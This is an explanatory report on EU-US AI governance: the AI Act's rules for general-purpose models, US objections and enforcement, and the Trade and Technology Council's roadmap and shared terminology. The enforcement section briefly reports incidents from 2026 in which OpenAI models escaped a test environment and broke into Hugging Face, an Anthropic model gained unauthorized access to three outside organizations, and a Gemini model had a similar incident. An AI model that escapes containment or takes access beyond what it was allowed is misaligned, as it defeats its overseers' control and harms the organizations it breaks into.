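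| Operations used in training | AI Act | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| 5×10²⁴ | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk | No report |
| 3×10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | No report |
| 2×10²⁶ | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | Report to the federal government |

The order had a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so a developer would have had to report such a model if it was trained with 3×10²⁵ operations. In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

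### What the final Act requires

The December 2023 agreement kept rules for the models themselves but divided those rules into two levels. Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to document training and testing for regulators, explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

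Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

Small developers therefore escaped most of what Parliament had wanted to require of everyone, which at least partly addressed the State Department's concern about costs. The department's preference for regulating use did not prevail, since a developer still has to document how it trained a model, and a very large model needs safety testing even if nobody puts it to a high-risk use. As for vagueness, the Act left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to show that they comply.

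### American developers after Biden

Donald Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The repeal ended the order's reporting requirement, but American companies offering general-purpose models in Europe still had to prepare for the Act.

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments that they shouldn't adopt the current draft of the code of practice, according to Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* quotes the phrase "excessively burdensome" and reports that Washington insisted on the code's withdrawal. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook*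 (2025) uses weaker wording and, like Bertuzzi and Whitford, limits the objection to the current draft.

Even on the milder reading, the U.S. approach had changed. Biden's officials had supported the law's aims and sent edits to particular provisions, while Trump's officials opposed adopting the draft code amid a broader campaign against European digital rules. Both administrations made similar complaints about burdens on developers, though the Trump administration's concerned a voluntary code.

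An EU official told Euronews (2025) that American companies remained "very proactive" in drafting the code and had not pulled back after the change of administration. Meta had already said in February that it would not sign. The Commission published the final code that July, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the signatories.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).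 The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

The hardest cases so far involve two American labs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Euronews reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

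By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January. It had not opened them, and a spokesperson said officials were still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The legal difficulty resembles the one the State Department raised in 2023. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape is not clearly such a test. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt how far the EU's powers extend. Google has disclosed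 a similar incident with its Gemini model, so the answer will affect more than two companies.

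## Joint work on AI terms and risk in the Trade and Technology Council

On 5 December 2022, two months after the non-paper, the Biden administration and the European Commission agreed on a plan for joint work on AI, the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). The co-chairs of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council (TTC) adopted it in Maryland, one day before the EU's member governments settled their position on the AI Act. The Roadmap, which changed no law, covered groundwork that any AI rules need, such as an agreed meaning for "bias" and a way to measure it.

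### The Roadmap's three expert groups

The Roadmap divided the work among three groups of experts.

| Group | First steps | Later aims |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Compare how EU, US and international documents use words such as "risk" | Agree on shared definitions |
| Standards and tools | Find international standards that interest both sides, and set criteria for judging tools | Fill and maintain a public repository of metrics and methods |
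| Risks | Decide how to track existing risks from use cases and incident reports | Build benchmarks for AI risks and forecast new ones |

It called these aims short-term and long-term but gave no dates.

The repository would have helped companies test their systems. Suppose the Ohio firm's scoring tool recommends 30% of men and 18% of women for interview. A common metric divides the lower rate by the higher, which gives 0.6. If both governments recommended this metric, the firm could run one test and show the result to an American agency and to its customer in Munich. The two sides might still disagree about whether 0.6 is acceptable. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, while EU law has no fixed figure. The Roadmap left this question open, because the choice of metrics would not "constrain or prejudge" either side's regulation.

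The tracker would have sorted AI risks by context and use, based on real incidents. If hiring tools from several firms rated women lower, for example, both governments would see the pattern, and the EU could consider it when updating its list of high-risk uses. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the Roadmap "a solid effort" to put earlier ideas for cooperation into practice.

The two governments also acknowledged that they might disagree about who should assess risks, whether the law should require risk management systems, and how to balance binding rules against voluntary ones. These are among the main questions the AI Act settles. Shared methods could lower the Ohio firm's cost of complying with the Act, but the firm would still have to comply.

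### How the glossary was made

The terms group published first. It released the first edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* with the Trade and Technology Council's fourth meeting, in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023. The experts chose terms that seemed essential to a risk-based approach and useful for cooperation. For each term, they set an EU definition beside a US one, where they had both, and then wrote an agreed definition.

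| Term | EU side's definition | US side's definition | Agreed definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system behaves as expected, even on inputs it has never met | A first estimate is close to later estimates | The EU side's |
| Safety | Reducing accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by machine learning systems | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | The US side's, from the standards body ISO |
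| Trustworthy AI | Lawful, ethical and robust | A list of qualities from the NIST framework, including safe, secure, explainable and fair | Both, one after the other |

The EU's definition of reliability was the easy choice because it suits a hiring tool, which should be able to process a CV in an unfamiliar layout. The US side had proposed a statistical definition, better suited to a growth figure that economists later revise.

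The choice of definition for "safety" had more consequences. A tool that unintentionally rejects qualified women would be a safety problem under the EU side's wording, because it behaves harmfully, but probably not under the ISO wording, because it does not endanger anyone's life, health or property. The glossary instead covers that kind of harm under "discrimination" and "harmful bias". This is close to the AI Act's approach, which lists safety and fundamental rights separately.

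The experts combined the EU and US definitions of trustworthy AI without resolving the difference between them. The EU's first condition is that a system complies with all applicable laws, which vary by place. The Ohio firm's tool could have every quality on NIST's list and be lawful in Ohio but unlawful in Munich because nobody had done a conformity assessment.

The experts were choosing among published definitions and seem to have cared more about which one fitted than about where it came from, so it would be a mistake to count these entries as European and American victories. The EU side's definition of safety came from Dario Amodei and colleagues, who worked in the United States, and the US side's definition of reliability came from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. For "profiling", the US side proposed the text of the EU's own data protection law.

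The first edition has 65 terms in five clusters. The cluster on the AI lifecycle, which includes "data poisoning", and the one on trustworthiness have 21 terms each. The technical attributes cluster has 15, the measurement cluster has six, and the governance cluster has two, "auditability" and "standard".

### The 41 terms left out

The governance cluster is small partly because the experts set aside many legal terms. Annex A lists 41 "pending" terms whose definitions they considered fixed, or impossible to change for now, because of legislation or other official processes in the EU or the United States. The list includes "artificial intelligence", "risk", "harm", "provider", "user", "foundation models" and "generative artificial intelligence".

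A company needs these terms to know whether the AI Act applies to it. The Ohio firm must ask whether its software counts as AI and whether the firm is a provider or a user, and the glossary could not help with either question. It also had no entry, agreed or pending, for "output", although one complaint in the non-paper was that the draft Act left that word undefined.

The Roadmap had named "risk" and "harm" as terms to define. "Risk" would have been hard to define even without the legislation. According to the Roadmap's appendix, NIST's draft framework defined risk by combining the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, good or bad. The final AI Act combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hiring tool that might find good candidates whom recruiters overlook therefore carries a positive risk in NIST's sense, but the Act's definition excludes that possibility.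 Estonia and Washington had taken opposite views on a similar issue in 2022, the weighing of a system's benefits.

The experts did not apply their rule perfectly. "Validation" appears among both the 65 agreed terms and the 41 pending ones. The agreed definition of "input data" uses the wording of the draft AI Act, which lawmakers were still negotiating.

### The consumer groups' objection

The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a network of 77 consumer and digital rights groups, raised concerns about shared definitions just before the council adopted the Roadmap. It pointed out that the Roadmap could influence how the EU put the AI Act into practice, including the meaning of "bias" and "risk" (TACD, 2022).

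The network and BEUC, which represents European consumer organizations, made a fuller objection on 16 February 2023. BEUC's *EU-US roadmap on AI risks interfering with EU’s artificial intelligence regulation* (2023) warned that officials could pre-empt the legislation by defining concepts such as "harm" and "bias" in the TTC while lawmakers were still debating them. BEUC's director general, Monique Goyens, said the matter belonged to "domestic legislators who are democratically accountable". The groups also complained that most consumer organizations had no part in the consultation while officials drafted the Roadmap. They feared that a narrow definition of bias would miss some kinds of discrimination that EU law covers.

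At a public event on the Roadmap, the Commission and NIST said that both sides would keep "full autonomy" and that the TTC would not produce standards, according to the EU-US Trade and Technology Dialogue's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI*.

Annex A addressed more of the objection three months later. The experts wrote that they had left out terms under legislative discussion "in order not to interfere". They may have been responding to the consumer groups, but the Commission had its own reasons not to negotiate the Act's definitions with a foreign government while Parliament and the Council were negotiating them.

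The answer works for "harm", which the experts set aside, but not for "bias", which they defined. Still, that definition had no legal force, and the fear that it would be narrow did not come true. It was fairly broad, covering bias from social and institutional expectations as well as from technical limits.

The groups' concern is more persuasive about technical standards. The Act requires providers to examine their data for bias, and companies can show compliance by following European standards that fill in the details. The first edition describes terminology as "a necessary basis for technical standards". If a standards body adopted a definition agreed in the TTC, that definition could therefore reach companies without a vote in Parliament.

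### The second edition

The Commission and NIST invited outside experts to comment on the glossary between 27 October and 24 November 2023 and received 34 contributions. The working group for the second edition had six members: three from NIST, one from the Commission, one from the Brussels think tank CEPS and one from the consultancy InTouchAI.eu. The group discarded comments on pending terms. It amended 24 terms and added 13, according to the second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, issued for the April 2024 meeting in Leuven, Belgium.

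Nobody had commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, and the working group took this as evidence of "an emerging consensus". That reads a lot into 34 contributions. People may have skipped a term like "structured data" because they had nothing to add, or because they had only four weeks to comment and cared more about terms like "bias".

Nine of the 13 new terms came from the outside comments. The other four seem to come from the pending list. An annex marks four new terms ("AI system", "lifecycle of an AI system", "training data" and "deep fake") with an unexplained asterisk, and all four match entries in the old Annex A. The first edition had already defined another pending term, "validation", so 36 of the 41 pending terms still had no agreed definition, including "risk", "harm", "provider" and "user".

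By then, legislation was a weaker reason for leaving these terms out, because the European Parliament had approved the final Act three weeks before the Leuven meeting. The experts cited the Act as their source for "deep fake" and "training data", and could have quoted its definition of "provider" in the same way. But the United States had no equivalent law, and a shared definition might have looked like American acceptance of the European one. The gaps also affected the new entries. The second edition defines a "prompt" as an input to a generative AI system, although the definition of "generative artificial intelligence" was still pending.

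"AI system" was the most important addition. The experts used the OECD's definition, which says that a machine-based system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The AI Act's definition is almost identical. Washington had earlier asked for a narrower definition, and the Transatlantic Leadership Network's *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance* had predicted in January 2023 that the terminology work would help the two sides understand each other on this point.

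The OECD offered convenient common ground because the United States and many EU countries belong to it, and the Roadmap already affirmed both sides' commitment to its recommendation on AI. Neither side had to adopt the other's law. But the glossary probably did not bring about the agreement, since its first edition had set aside the term "artificial intelligence" and the EU's negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, four months before the second edition appeared.

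The shared wording also does not settle some cases, such as expert systems. The second edition describes an expert system as an "automated" system that works by if-then rules, which leaves open whether it is AI. But in the entry for "knowledge representation", the experts gave an expert system as an example of a symbolic AI system.

### A voluntary code moves to the G7

At the Luleå meeting, the US and EU also announced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The code took less time than the AI Act because it needed no legislation, and work on it soon moved to the G7, in which the EU also takes part. The G7 published its code on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110.

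The European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council (2021-2024)* (2024), a list of the council's results, credits the TTC with starting the discussions that the G7 then took up. However, G7 leaders had launched their own talks on generative AI in Hiroshima about ten days before the TTC's Luleå meeting, so the TTC did not start the G7's work on the subject, though it may have contributed the idea of a code.

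The TTC's co-chairs endorsed the G7 code in January 2024. In their joint statement from Leuven (White House, 2024), they encouraged developers of advanced AI to apply the code and said it complemented each side's own rules. The code, which carries no fines for developers that ignore it, is separate from the EU's later code of practice under the AI Act.

### The two AI bodies

At Leuven, the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that tested advanced models, promised to set up a dialogue and planned to exchange scientific information on benchmarks, potential risks and technological trends. Science|Business reported that the two would work together on tools to evaluate AI models, which goes further than the joint statement. The Commission's list describes the dialogue as already "established", but the statement only commits to establishing it.

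The AI Office would enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, while the American institute relied on voluntary cooperation from developers. Sharing test methods was useful to both, but an American test result would not by itself have satisfied a European legal duty.

In November 2024, officials from both sides also met in San Francisco as part of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* describes a review there of a joint safety testing exercise. The bilateral dialogue shows no sign of activity after January 2025. That June, the Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

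### The missing repository and the end of the meetings

The repository and the tracker seem never to have appeared. The Roadmap says only that the two sides "intend to work together" on a repository, though the Transatlantic Leadership Network wrote in January 2023 that the Roadmap had "launched" it. At the public event, officials described the repository as a longer-term goal. Neither project is on the Commission's 2024 list of results. The Leuven statement, issued sixteen months after the Roadmap was adopted, still promised "progress with the implementation" of the Roadmap, but its AI section does not mention either project.

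The Leuven meeting was the council's sixth and apparently its last. In January 2024, Commission Vice-President Margrethe Vestager had said the EU wanted to keep the council, "maybe as a second generation", according to Agence Europe's *EU hopes to maintain EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2024). *The Trade and Technology Council* (Barfield, 2024) reported that US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo urged businesses and civil society groups to "demand" that the next administration continue it.

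Nobody seems to have abolished the council. In January 2025, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Future of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* found it unclear whether the council would survive Trump's return, and reported a widespread view that it had made only limited progress. In March, *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, noted that at least one scheduled meeting had not taken place. In one of its scenarios, Washington would ignore the council until it stopped operating in practice, which appears to have happened.

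Relations have since worsened for reasons that have little to do with AI. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, identifies Trump's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 as a turning point for European officials. The TTC had already been idle for well over a year by then, but the attempt makes a revival less likely. Scott argues that the two sides are gradually moving closer on AI governance, but that mistrust prevents them from working together. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported in November that Europeans were resisting the Trump administration's plans for a different, US-led AI partnership.
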